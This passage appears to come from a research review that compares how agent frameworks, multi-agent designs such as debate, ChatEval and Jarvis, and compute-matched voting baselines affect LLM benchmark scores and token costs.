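On average, changing the framework moved the score by 12.4 points, and changing the model moved it by 14.2. These averages are close in large part because of ConVerse, the security benchmark. Without it, they are 9.6 points for frameworks and 12.7 for models. ConVerse also has the largest single gap between frameworks, in the travel setting, where Gemini resisted 60.0% of attacks under LangGraph and 93.8% under LlamaIndex.

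Chance probably inflates all of these ranges. The models ran at temperature 1.0, and the results table has no error bars. If each score had a standard error of four points, the gap between the best and worst of three equally good frameworks would average almost seven points. Chance widens the ranges for both frameworks and models, so it also makes the two look more similar in size than they are. Emde and colleagues acknowledge the noise and warn against reading much into any single pair of scores, but noise is unlikely to account for gaps of 30 points.

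For one combination, they read the traces to see what had gone wrong. In their setup, smolagents requires the agent to call a tool at every step, which led GPT-5-mini to question the simulated user repeatedly on MACS. The benchmark allows only five clarifying questions, and after that the tool returned an error stating that the maximum number of turns had been reached. GPT-5-mini misread the error, reworded its question and called the same tool again, up to 23 times. It often completed the task in the end, but used at least ten times as many tokens as other models. Other models handled smolagents without trouble, and GPT-5-mini did not get stuck in other frameworks, so neither the framework nor the model alone was enough to cause the loop.

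The loop is better evidence about token and step use than about accuracy. Emde and colleagues use it to explain why GPT-5-mini did worst under smolagents on MACS, but their table shows that result only for travel, where the model scored 59.8 under smolagents and 60.8 under LangGraph. On mortgages, GPT-5-mini did best under smolagents, by nine points. Such changes in the ranking of frameworks also affect comparisons between models. Under a tighter limit on tokens or steps, the loop could have lowered the score considerably.

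### One agent definition in four frameworks

In *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)*, Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025) at Oracle tried to make an agent's design portable by describing it in a file that does not depend on any framework. Adapters then translate the file for LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and WayFlow, Oracle's own library. Their main test used a single agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools, a pattern known as ReAct, so the results show how frameworks handle tools and prompts but not communication between agents.

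Amini and colleagues used three benchmarks. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short factual questions, and the agent could search the web for the answers. BIRD-SQL requires the agent to write database queries. τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and they used its retail tasks. The scores below are percentages.

| Framework | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 mini | SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B | BIRD-SQL, GPT-4.1 | τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 |
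|---|---|---|---|---|
| WayFlow | 79.0 | 79.2 | 54.1 | 64.7 |
| LangGraph | 75.5 | 77.6 | 53.7 | 71.5 |
| AutoGen | 67.9 | 54.9 | 54.1 | 73.5 |
| CrewAI | 81.1 | 82.3 | 54.3 | 62.5 |

The framework made almost no difference on BIRD-SQL, where the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.6 points, or about nine of 1,534 questions. On SimpleQA with Meta's Llama, the gap was 27.4 points. AutoGen came last there but first on τ²-Bench, so the results do not show that it is generally weak.

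Amini and colleagues suggest several causes for the score differences. AutoGen did not support tool calls from models that lack a built-in format for them, which lowered its score with Llama. It was also the fastest framework in that test, at 3.38 seconds per question, perhaps because the agent made fewer successful searches. On τ²-Bench, the frameworks added different instructions around the system prompt and differed in how they asked the model to use tools. Database queries, by contrast, take only a few steps, so these differences have less chance to affect the result. The team did not remove the causes one at a time, so its explanations are plausible but untested.

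CrewAI scored highest on SimpleQA but was the slowest of the four frameworks. With Llama it took 8.12 seconds per question, about twice as long as LangGraph. It also needed extra instructions to set up the agent's task, so its prompts were slightly different from the others. Even when frameworks share a definition of an agent, differences in how they implement it can affect both score and speed.

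### As important as the model, or only when something breaks?

These results are less contradictory than they appear, because the frameworks controlled more in some experiments than in others. Rasheed and colleagues supplied the prompts and used questions that could be answered in two model calls. Emde and colleagues kept the frameworks' own prompts and error messages, and their tasks involved many tool calls. A framework default with a small effect at each step can have a large effect over thirty steps. BIRD-SQL, which has short tasks, also fits this pattern.

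However, long conversations don't always produce large gaps between frameworks. The company Arklex simulated 800 difficult conversations across LangChain, CrewAI, OpenAI's Agents SDK and PydanticAI, all with GPT-5.4. Overall scores differed by only 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the company considers small enough to be noise. GPT-5.4 is stronger than the three models in MASEval and may cope better with awkward prompts and error messages. If so, framework effects might shrink over time, but a single vendor's test is weak evidence for that.

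The result also depends on which models a study compares. Emde and colleagues deliberately chose models at a similar price, and they expect the choice of model would matter more in a comparison between cheap and expensive ones. The Corral project, which tests agents on scientific tasks, included models of very different ability. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains. They estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in a domain from separate diagnostic questions, then fitted a statistical model to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

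The 1.5% in Corral comes from comparing two ways of calling tools inside the same evaluation program, not two software libraries. In the ReAct version, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, while in the other it sends tool calls through a structured interface. Ríos-García and colleagues kept everything else identical, including the tools, task descriptions and step limit. The format of tool calls mattered little on these tasks, but the result is much weaker evidence about frameworks with different system prompts, memory or retry rules. Shares of variance also depend on what is compared, and with three models of similar ability, the choice of model would have explained less of the variance.

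Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents with the same model but different frameworks agree on 85–93% of tasks, while those with the same framework but different models agree on 47–88%. But when Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested agents built from four scaffolds and four models on reproducing the results of 48 social science papers, performance varied substantially with both scaffold and model.

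Researchers have attributed several of the large framework effects to breakdowns. AutoGen ran out of quota in one study and lacked support for a model's tool format in another. GPT-5-mini got caught in a loop that smolagents had helped to create, though this mainly increased its token use. These cases favour the view that frameworks matter mainly when something breaks. But nobody has published a similar analysis of Haiku's 30.9-point gap on MACS or Gemini's 33.8-point gap on ConVerse, and either could come from ordinary differences in prompts. Until someone explains those gaps, it remains possible that the choice of framework matters as much as the choice between similar models.

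Whether a breakdown should count depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing software should count it, because its customers would also get no answer. A researcher testing whether debate improves reasoning should report it separately, because a run that stops for lack of quota gives no evidence about debate. A table that combines breakdowns and completed runs in one accuracy column serves neither purpose well.

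Other parts of the scaffold can matter more than the library. The earlier Corral paper, *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, tested agents in four areas of chemistry and materials science. Success depended critically on how well the tools matched the task, which the researchers measured by comparing embeddings of the task and tool descriptions. The choice between ReAct and structured tool calling mattered little. A more sophisticated reasoning loop couldn't make up for poorly matched tools. When the model already had strong subject knowledge, the agent scaffold could add overhead without a meaningful gain.

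Agent Spec's results on SimpleQA show the same order of importance. GPT-4.1 mini scored 17.8% on its own and between 67.9% and 81.1% as an agent with web search, so access to search added at least 50 points in every framework. Amini and colleagues then replaced the ReAct agent with a fixed sequence of steps that breaks up hard questions, searches for each part and checks the draft answer. AutoGen and CrewAI could not run this design, but it raised the score from 79.0% to 88.1% in WayFlow and from 75.5% to 85.3% in LangGraph. Changing the design thus added nine or ten points, while the two frameworks differed by about three.

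## How much does the orchestration design change the score in one common test setup?

The effect of a design is hard to judge from published scores, because each design comes with its own code, prompts and scoring. Several teams have therefore rebuilt well-known designs in a common setup that gives each one the same model, questions, tools and scoring rules.

### Six designs on one base

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six multi-agent designs in a program called BenchAgent. They used GPT-4.1 for all six and for a single-agent baseline called Core. Each system answered 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks three times.

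Core is much more than a bare model call. It can take up to 15 steps per question, may call a search helper for up to 10 more steps, and has instructions to use its tools and verify answers when needed. Its only tool on nine of the benchmarks was a Python interpreter, but on HotpotQA it had the full set, including web search.

The six designs work as follows:

- EvoAgent starts with three differently worded expert prompts and has the model combine and mutate them into new ones. A final model call merges the answers of five candidates. The search starts afresh on every question.
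- ChatEval has a mathematics expert, a logic expert and a critical-thinking expert speak in turn for two rounds, after which an extractor produces the final answer.
- LLM-Debate has two identical copies of Core take turns over three rounds. An aggregator then writes the answer from their discussion.
- Jarvis has a controller that splits the question into tasks, hands them to executors and combines the results.
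- CAMEL pairs an agent in the role of a user, who gives instructions and feedback, with an assistant for up to three rounds. Core then writes the final answer.
- AutoGen pairs a copy of Core with a critic that has no tools, for up to five rounds. The last answer from Core counts.

AIME has 30 competition math problems, DROP and HotpotQA test reading comprehension, and MBPP requires writing short Python programs. IFEval tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as those on length and format. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over the three runs.

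| Benchmark | Core | EvoAgent | ChatEval | LLM-Debate | Jarvis | CAMEL | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.2 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 93.4 | 88.8 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| MATH | 67.7 | 62.8 | 60.8 | 68.4 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 41.1 |
| AIME | 48.9 | 36.7 | 4.4 | 27.8 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 17.8 |
| BBH | 78.3 | 94.6 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 53.0 | 60.3 | 66.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.3 | 85.8 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 60.5 | 70.2 |
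| DROP | 90.2 | 94.5 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 84.3 |
| HotpotQA | 63.1 | 69.8 | 59.7 | 66.7 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| HumanEval | 85.0 | 81.2 | 85.5 | 94.7 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 61.1 |
| MBPP | 68.5 | 72.2 | 76.1 | 72.9 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 73.8 |
| IFEval | 63.1 | 65.6 | 85.3 | 53.2 | 43.0 | 60.4 | 67.6 |
| All questions | 76.65 | 79.70 | 74.94 | 74.69 | 69.32 | 68.59 | 67.89 |
| Tokens per question | 23,713 | 30,037 | 103,023 | 32,987 | 8,654 | 7,725 | 11,635 |

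The best and worst designs were almost 12 points apart on the same model. In every run, EvoAgent scored about three points above Core, and the other five designs scored below Core. Using more tokens did not reliably raise the score; ChatEval, for example, used more than four times as many as Core and scored lower.

HotpotQA makes the other designs' average token use look low relative to Core's, because Core used about 78,000 tokens per question on it, several times its usual amount. Debate used 1.39 times as many tokens as Core over all ten benchmarks, but about 2.1 times as many when HotpotQA is excluded. EvoAgent's count may be too low. It uses 16 candidate prompts per question, yet its recorded token use was only 27% higher than Core's overall, and lower than Core's on BBH and DROP. Fu and colleagues did not estimate token use where records were missing, which might explain the low count.

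### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

Debate raised accuracy on HumanEval by 9.67 points, or about 13 of the 131 functions. On AIME it lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 27.8%, a drop of about six of the 30 problems. ChatEval gained 22.25 points on IFEval but solved only one or two AIME problems per run. Neither Core nor any of the designs came first on every benchmark.

The losses on AIME have little effect on the pooled score because AIME supplies less than 1% of the questions. If all ten benchmarks count equally, debate averages 71.7% and ChatEval 69.2%, which reverses their order in the pooled results. Equal weighting also cuts EvoAgent's lead over Core from 3.1 points to 1.2. The lead also falls to 1.2 points if the pooled score excludes BBH, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of EvoAgent's extra correct answers.

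Some gains may come from correcting a weakness in the baseline. Core is instructed to keep its final answers concise, which is a poor fit for IFEval, where a prompt may require a minimum length. ChatEval could have gained many of its 22 points because its extractor returned a fuller response, even without the discussion between experts. Fu and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to check by running Core without the instruction.

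A multi-agent system can also beat a single agent on some tasks in a benchmark and lose to it on others. *MAC-Bench* (2026) compares several multi-agent systems with a single ReAct agent on 48 tasks. One of them, Meta-Team, did better than the single agent on 15 tasks, worse on 13 and equally well on 20. Its average lead was 2.00 points, with a 95% interval from −6.14 to 10.05, so a different set of 48 tasks could easily have put the single agent ahead.

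### How a team loses a correct answer

To find where accuracy was lost, Fu and colleagues compared the first answer in a ChatEval discussion with the final output. They used the 371 questions from one GSM8K run for which a program could extract a number from the mathematics expert's first reply.

| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 314 | 36 | 350 |
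| Wrong | 6 | 15 | 21 |

The first answer was right on 94.3% of the questions and the final answer on 86.3%, so the team would have scored 8 percentage points higher by keeping its first answer.

In one of the six repairs, discussion worked as it should. The mathematics expert first answered −10 to a question about two workers' wages, then changed to 20 after later replies distinguished one worker's current pay from the other's starting pay. But one of the 36 losses had little to do with discussion. The question gave 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges, of which someone ate 2. The first answer and the last recorded answer from any expert were both 12, but the system's final output was 10. Something similar happened on a GAIA task, where the mathematics expert answered "Finance" all four times and the recorded prediction was "clothing". In cases like these, the error arose somewhere between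 the agents' last message and the scored output, not from the agents talking each other out of the right answer. Fu and colleagues do not report how many of the 36 losses were of this kind.

A high starting accuracy makes a net loss more likely. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a simple model of debate gives each wrong answer a chance r of repair in a round and each right answer a chance l of loss. If a share p of the answers is right at the start, the change in accuracy is

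(1 − p)·r − p·l,

which is negative whenever p is greater than r/(r + l). In the ChatEval run, r was 6/21, or 28.6%, and l was 36/350, or 10.3%. Treating the whole discussion as one round puts the threshold at 73.5%. ChatEval repaired a larger share of its wrong answers than it lost of its right ones, but it started with so few wrong answers that it still came out behind. At the same rates, a model that was right half the time would gain about nine points.

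The rates probably differ on other tasks, though. Core solved only about half of the AIME problems, which left many wrong answers to repair, yet every multi-agent design did worse than Core. On hard problems, agents may seldom repair wrong answers and easily abandon right ones. Even the GSM8K repair rate is uncertain, because the sample had only 21 wrong first answers.

### A different order on GAIA

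Fu and colleagues ran the same designs on GAIA's 165 validation tasks, this time with the full set of tools and only one run each. They then repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model.

| Design | GPT-4.1 | Tokens per task, GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 37.6% | 459,653 | 30.9% |
| EvoAgent | 36.4% | 1,573,919 | 24.2% |
| ChatEval | 38.2% | 1,886,518 | 19.4% |
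| LLM-Debate | 37.0% | 414,812 | 17.6% |
| Jarvis | 46.7% | 332,286 | 26.1% |
| CAMEL | 39.4% | 468,587 | 25.5% |
| AutoGen | 35.8% | 383,191 | 18.8% |

Jarvis scored seven points lower than Core on the ten benchmarks, but on GAIA with GPT-4.1 it solved 77 tasks and Core solved 62. The other five designs were within three tasks of Core, which is too close to rank them with much confidence. With Qwen3-32B, Core scored higher than every other design, and debate scored 13 points lower than Core. The effect of a design therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

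Changing the model had a larger effect than any of these designs. Core solved 108 of the tasks (65.5%) with GLM-5, a newer model, 28 points more than with GPT-4.1.

A seventh system reached a similar score using only GPT-4.1. Fu and colleagues ran a team of four roles (planner, solver, verifier and writer) in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it solved 110 tasks. They present this as a separate case study because the software and limits were different. The score also calls for caution because the team did better on GAIA's hardest level (69.2%) than on its easiest (60.4%), while every design in the table did far worse on the hardest. The surviving logs contain only three web searches, and in one logged task the solver gave the right figure from a wildlife database with no recorded lookup. GAIA's public validation data include the reference answers, and these agents read the task files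 directly, so a leak would be worth ruling out.

### What the rebuilt designs can stand for

The names in these tables refer to BenchAgent's versions, not to the original systems. In a side check, Fu and colleagues compared official implementations or published scores with independent rebuilds on six benchmarks. The average gap was 2.9 points for both debate and Jarvis, 5.1 for AutoGen and 6.8 for EvoAgent, whose largest gap was 12.7. Gaps of this size could change how the designs rank. Some of them may reflect different base models, and the rebuilds ran outside BenchAgent, so the check is only a rough guide to how faithful BenchAgent's versions are.

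AutoGen's last place needs the most qualification, because this pairing of an agent with a critic used only about half as many tokens as Core. The largest saving was on HotpotQA, where it used about 5,700 tokens per question to Core's 78,000. A low score there could just mean that it looked up less. But a lack of tokens can't explain the result on MATH, where AutoGen used slightly more than Core and still scored 26.6 points lower. The critic doesn't receive the full record of the first agent's tool use, so it may object to calculations without seeing the code behind them. Giving the critic that record, or removing the critic, could test this explanation.

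The three runs used the same questions, so the small spread between them shows that the scores are repeatable on those questions, but not that they would hold on new ones. The scoring is also lenient on DROP and HotpotQA, where an answer counts as correct if its word-overlap score reaches 0.3 out of 1.

### Against a plain model call

Core is a demanding baseline, and the same designs compare more favourably with a weaker one. In MASLab, Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent methods with a single model call without tools. They tested two older open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, medicine and programming. The table gives the most relevant rows, in per cent.

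| Method | Average, Llama | Average, Qwen | HumanEval, Llama | HumanEval, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 58.9 | 62.1 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Single call, step-by-step reasoning | 61.1 | 62.6 | 85.4 | 93.9 |
| Self-consistency | 61.6 | 63.8 | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| Debate | 62.4 | 63.6 | 84.8 | 90.2 |
| AutoGen | 53.8 | 57.6 | 51.2 | 75.6 |

Debate beat the single call by 3.5 points with Llama and 1.5 with Qwen. With Llama, however, a prompt to reason step by step produced a gain more than half as large without adding any agents. Self-consistency scored within a point of debate on both models, although this comparison doesn't control for computation.

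MASLab also uses an improved version of debate. Huang and colleagues found that the original code often failed to extract answers from responses by matching text, so they had a model produce the final answer instead. They report that this raised debate's performance significantly. They changed only the last step, the same stage where ChatEval lost its correct answer about the fruit.

Formatting errors can also stop a team before it reaches an answer. AgentVerse, another system in MASLab, begins by having the model recruit a set number of experts in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting errors caused 57% of AgentVerse's failures on MATH and 53% on MMLU-Pro. A single call has no recruitment step, so it can't fail this way.

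AutoGen averaged about five points lower than the single call with both models. Most of that gap comes from the two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. On the other eight benchmarks, AutoGen trailed by only 1.4 points with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen. Its lower average therefore mainly reflects trouble producing code that passes the tests, rather than poor reasoning in general.

Huang and colleagues also tested GAIA with GPT-4.1. Whether debate seems to help there depends on the baseline. The single call solved 17.0% of the tasks, and debate without tools solved 24.9%. In BenchAgent, where both debate and the single agent had tools, debate scored 0.6 points lower. MASLab's ReAct agent, a single agent with tools, solved 46.1%, so debate without tools achieved only a small part of the improvement over the single call that the model could reach with tools.

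### Which tasks gain from more agents?

BenchAgent's designs differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a task suits a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used simpler designs to study this. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with three working agents:

- Independent: the agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs together.
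- Decentralised: the agents debate for three rounds and reach a consensus.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the work, checks the results and combines them.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

Kim and colleagues tested all five designs with up to nine models on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. They gave each design the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget. Every benchmark required the agents to act and respond to what they found. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's average score. The independent team's results are not evidence against self-consistency, because that team doesn't vote on its answers.

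| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research by a junior analyst | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% (centralised), +2% (independent) |
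| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The centralised team raised the average score on Finance Agent from 34.9% to 63.1% but lowered it on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 28.2%. The average relative change over all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, which is a poor summary of the individual results.

Kim and colleagues read the logs from these two extremes. In one PlanCraft task, the single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted it, in three turns. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting, which was the only necessary job. In the finance tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while others went through company filings and operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The single agent had to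 do all this in sequence and covered less.

From this they conclude that teams help when a task divides into parts that agents can work on separately, and hurt when each step depends on the last. The idea is plausible and fits the logs, but they did not measure how well each task divides separately from the results. Their complexity score for each benchmark is partly based on how much teams lost on it, so it is unsuitable for predicting those losses. The score is also nearly the same for Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419), although their results were opposite.

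They also propose a rule, based on a regression over all 260 combinations, that adding agents should help when a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks and hurt when it solves more. The reasoning resembles the arithmetic of answer loss, since a strong agent leaves few errors to fix while coordination still uses part of the budget. In a check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. However, each case had only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 points either way.

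The statistics behind the 45% are weak. Kim and colleagues calculated it by dividing the estimated effect of adding agents by the estimate of how that effect changes with the single agent's score. The first estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The second is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The single agent's score remains a significant predictor, and they take this as confirming the rule. But its coefficient is positive, which mainly means that tasks a single agent does well on are also easier for teams.

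Newer models also seem to fit the rule that lower single-agent scores go with larger gains from a team. On BrowseComp-Plus, moving from a single agent to the best team raised the score from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Part of this pattern could arise by chance. An unlucky single-agent run lowers the baseline and raises the team's apparent gain by the same amount, so low baselines tend to go with large gains even when the design has no effect.

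BenchAgent's results provide an independent test of Kim and colleagues' rule. Core scored above 45% on all ten of BenchAgent's main benchmarks, so the rule predicts that teams will score lower than Core on every one. On seven of them, however, at least one team beat Core. Kim and colleagues limit their rule to tasks that need interaction, which excludes most of these benchmarks. The rule does apply to GAIA, where Core scored below 45% with both models. Three of the six teams beat Core there with GPT-4.1, and none did with Qwen3-32B.

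The most direct test is a preregistered study by Yang and Shi (2026), *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* It compared the standard agent in τ²-bench with a centralised team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser on the benchmark's customer-service tasks. Across 12 combinations of model and subject area, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent (95% interval, 12 to 44 points lower). In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

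That team's orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the tools it was directing, and the database agent carried out exactly as written only about a quarter of its orders to change records. Yang and Shi had prepared a corrected version but did not run it on the full set of tasks. Their result counts against applying the 45% rule to any centralised team without testing it, but a team whose orchestrator could see the tools might have done considerably better.

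## Does debate itself raise the score, or do the extra answers?

A debate among three agents over three rounds takes nine model calls per question, so its lead over a single call may come from the extra answers alone. Debate and self-consistency nearly tied in MASLab, which supports this explanation, but that comparison was not matched for compute.

An evaluator can test this in two ways. The first is to have the agents vote before they read each other's answers and again after the debate, which shows whether revising improved the answers they already had. The second is to compare the debate's score with that of a vote over nine independent answers, which shows whether the six later calls would have been better used for fresh attempts. A debate may improve on its own opening vote and still score lower than the vote over nine independent answers.

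### What rereading costs

Suppose a question takes q tokens and every answer takes a tokens. Each agent keeps its history and reads everyone's latest answer. In round 1 it reads only the question. In round 2 it reads the question, its own first answer and two others, or q + 3a tokens. In round 3 the total is q + 6a. With n agents and R rounds, the team reads

nRq + n²a·R(R − 1)/2

tokens, so the reading grows with the square of the number of agents. The table uses q = 100 and a = 200.

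| | Debate, three agents and three rounds | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 9 | 9 |
| Output tokens | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Input tokens | 6,300 | 900 |
| All tokens | 8,100 | 2,700 |

The debate has to beat a vote over nine independent answers if the two methods are matched on calls, or over 27 if they are matched on total tokens. Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. If an output token cost five times as much, a vote over about 14 answers would cost the same as this debate. All three comparisons are "compute-matched", but a debate could beat the vote in one and lose to it in another.

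Measurements come close to this arithmetic. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran three-by-three debates and nine-answer votes on 23 open-weight models. The debates generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the votes, but used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long.

Some studies instead give both methods the same cap on output. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) allowed 960 generated tokens per question. Voting split these tokens across three calls, and a debate between two agents and a moderator split them across seven. MuSiQue, one of its two benchmarks, has questions that require several facts from different passages. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two 8B models.

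| Benchmark and model | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate's win with Llama on MuSiQue is hard to interpret because debate used more than twice as many calls as voting and several times the output, even though both had the same token cap. The votes there typically used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, and the debates used between 422 and 518. On GSM8K, the cap may have hurt debate, since it left each agent only 192 tokens for its first solution and 64 for its closing statement. Ministral's vote also did much worse than its single answer. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a temperature setting that produced bad arithmetic and some empty answers.

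### Debate against simpler baselines

This objection arose soon after multi-agent debate was introduced. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that debate scored lower than self-consistency on GSM8K when both used the same number of responses.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, extended the criticism to five published methods, including Du and colleagues' debate, ChatEval and AgentVerse. They ran each method on nine benchmarks with four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1), and adjusted the number of rounds so that each method used about six calls. The main baseline was chain-of-thought, a single call that tells the model to think step by step. None of the five methods significantly beat it in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model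 and benchmark.

Some of their GPT-4o mini results, in per cent, show why that figure should be interpreted with caution. They did not apply self-consistency to programming, where many different programs can be correct.

| Benchmark | Plain call | Chain-of-thought | Self-consistency | Du and colleagues' debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
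| MATH | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| HumanEval | 66.7 | 78.1 | – | 68.1 |

On MMLU, the instruction to think step by step was worth 15 points by itself. The prompts for Du and colleagues' debate did not include it, and neither did ChatEval's. When Zhang and colleagues added it to both, debate improved. The low win rate therefore partly measures a difference in prompts, and so does the comparison with self-consistency, which voted over step-by-step answers. Across the five methods, debate did beat the plain call in 34 of 45 comparisons with GPT-4o mini. (The paper's text has Du and colleagues' method losing to chain-of-thought on all nine benchmarks with this model, but its own table has it ahead on GSM8K and MATH and level on MMLU-Pro.)

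Their test of larger token budgets is harder to dismiss. As they allowed more tokens, self-consistency kept improving, while the debate methods either showed no steady improvement or improved but still scored lower than self-consistency.

Ferreira and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison. Debate and voting used the same model, spread of temperatures, number of generations (nine) and questions, usually 100 per benchmark. CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five options. The table shows the average percentage accuracy across the 23 models.

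| Benchmark | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 |

Debate clearly beat a single agent except on arithmetic, where most models were already near 100%. It never clearly beat the vote, and on CommonsenseQA it did clearly worse. With the same number of calls, extra answers can therefore account for the whole gain. With the same total number of tokens, the vote could have included about three times as many answers, though its accuracy might not have risen much further.

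Two faults in the test setup nearly led to different conclusions. In the first runs, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points because some models that reason at length had filled their context windows with earlier messages and returned empty final answers, which were marked wrong. Rerunning the tests with larger windows reduced the gap to 0.06 points. The other fault favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, eight reasoning models ran with a default limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off many independent answers mid-derivation, while debaters could finish early by building on one another's answers. Debate led by 3.2 points with the limit and trailed by 0.6 without it. Each fault changed the gap by more than any real difference between debate and voting that the study found on these benchmarks, except on CommonsenseQA.

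### More accurate agents, less useful votes

Besides adding extra answers, debate asks the model to reconsider, which could help even if the other agents contributed nothing. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with teams of ten identical agents over three rounds. In one control, each agent received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In another, it saw reasoning that other agents had written about unrelated problems. Each team used 30 calls and voted at the end.

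The study used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks: GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger, less common ones, and a set of difficult MMLU subjects. The table compares the average agent's score in the final round with the score of the team's vote, both in per cent.

| Benchmark and model | Average agent, debate | Average agent, revising alone | Vote, debate | Vote, revising alone |
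|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 | 56.1 | 54.0 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 | 36.9 | 32.2 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 | 14.4 | 37.3 | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 | 59.9 | 62.2 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 | 43.8 | 42.4 | 45.0 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 | 59.0 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 65.3 |

In three of the six rows, individual agents scored higher after debating than after revising alone, but in every row a vote among the debating agents scored lower than a vote among those that revised alone. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, voting added seven points when agents had worked alone and less than three when they had debated. Agents that have read one another's answers make more of the same mistakes, so a vote can correct fewer of them.

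Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this as sycophantic conformity. With Qwen on MMLU-Hard, agents gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time, and final agreement reached 90.1%, compared with 81.7% when they revised alone. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 74.3% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 60.7%. On GSM-Hard, agents conformed almost as much when they saw two other agents' answers as when they saw nine. But the conformity rate also counts agents that adopt a correct answer, so a high rate isn't always bad. After reading the others' answers on GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and gave up 6.9% of their right ones.

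The oddest result came from the control with unrelated reasoning, where Qwen's vote on GSM-Hard reached 63.2%, higher than with either debate or revising alone. The unrelated text was still competent arithmetic and may have served as a worked example. But relevant arguments did no better here, which counts somewhat against the idea that agents benefit by checking each other's reasoning.

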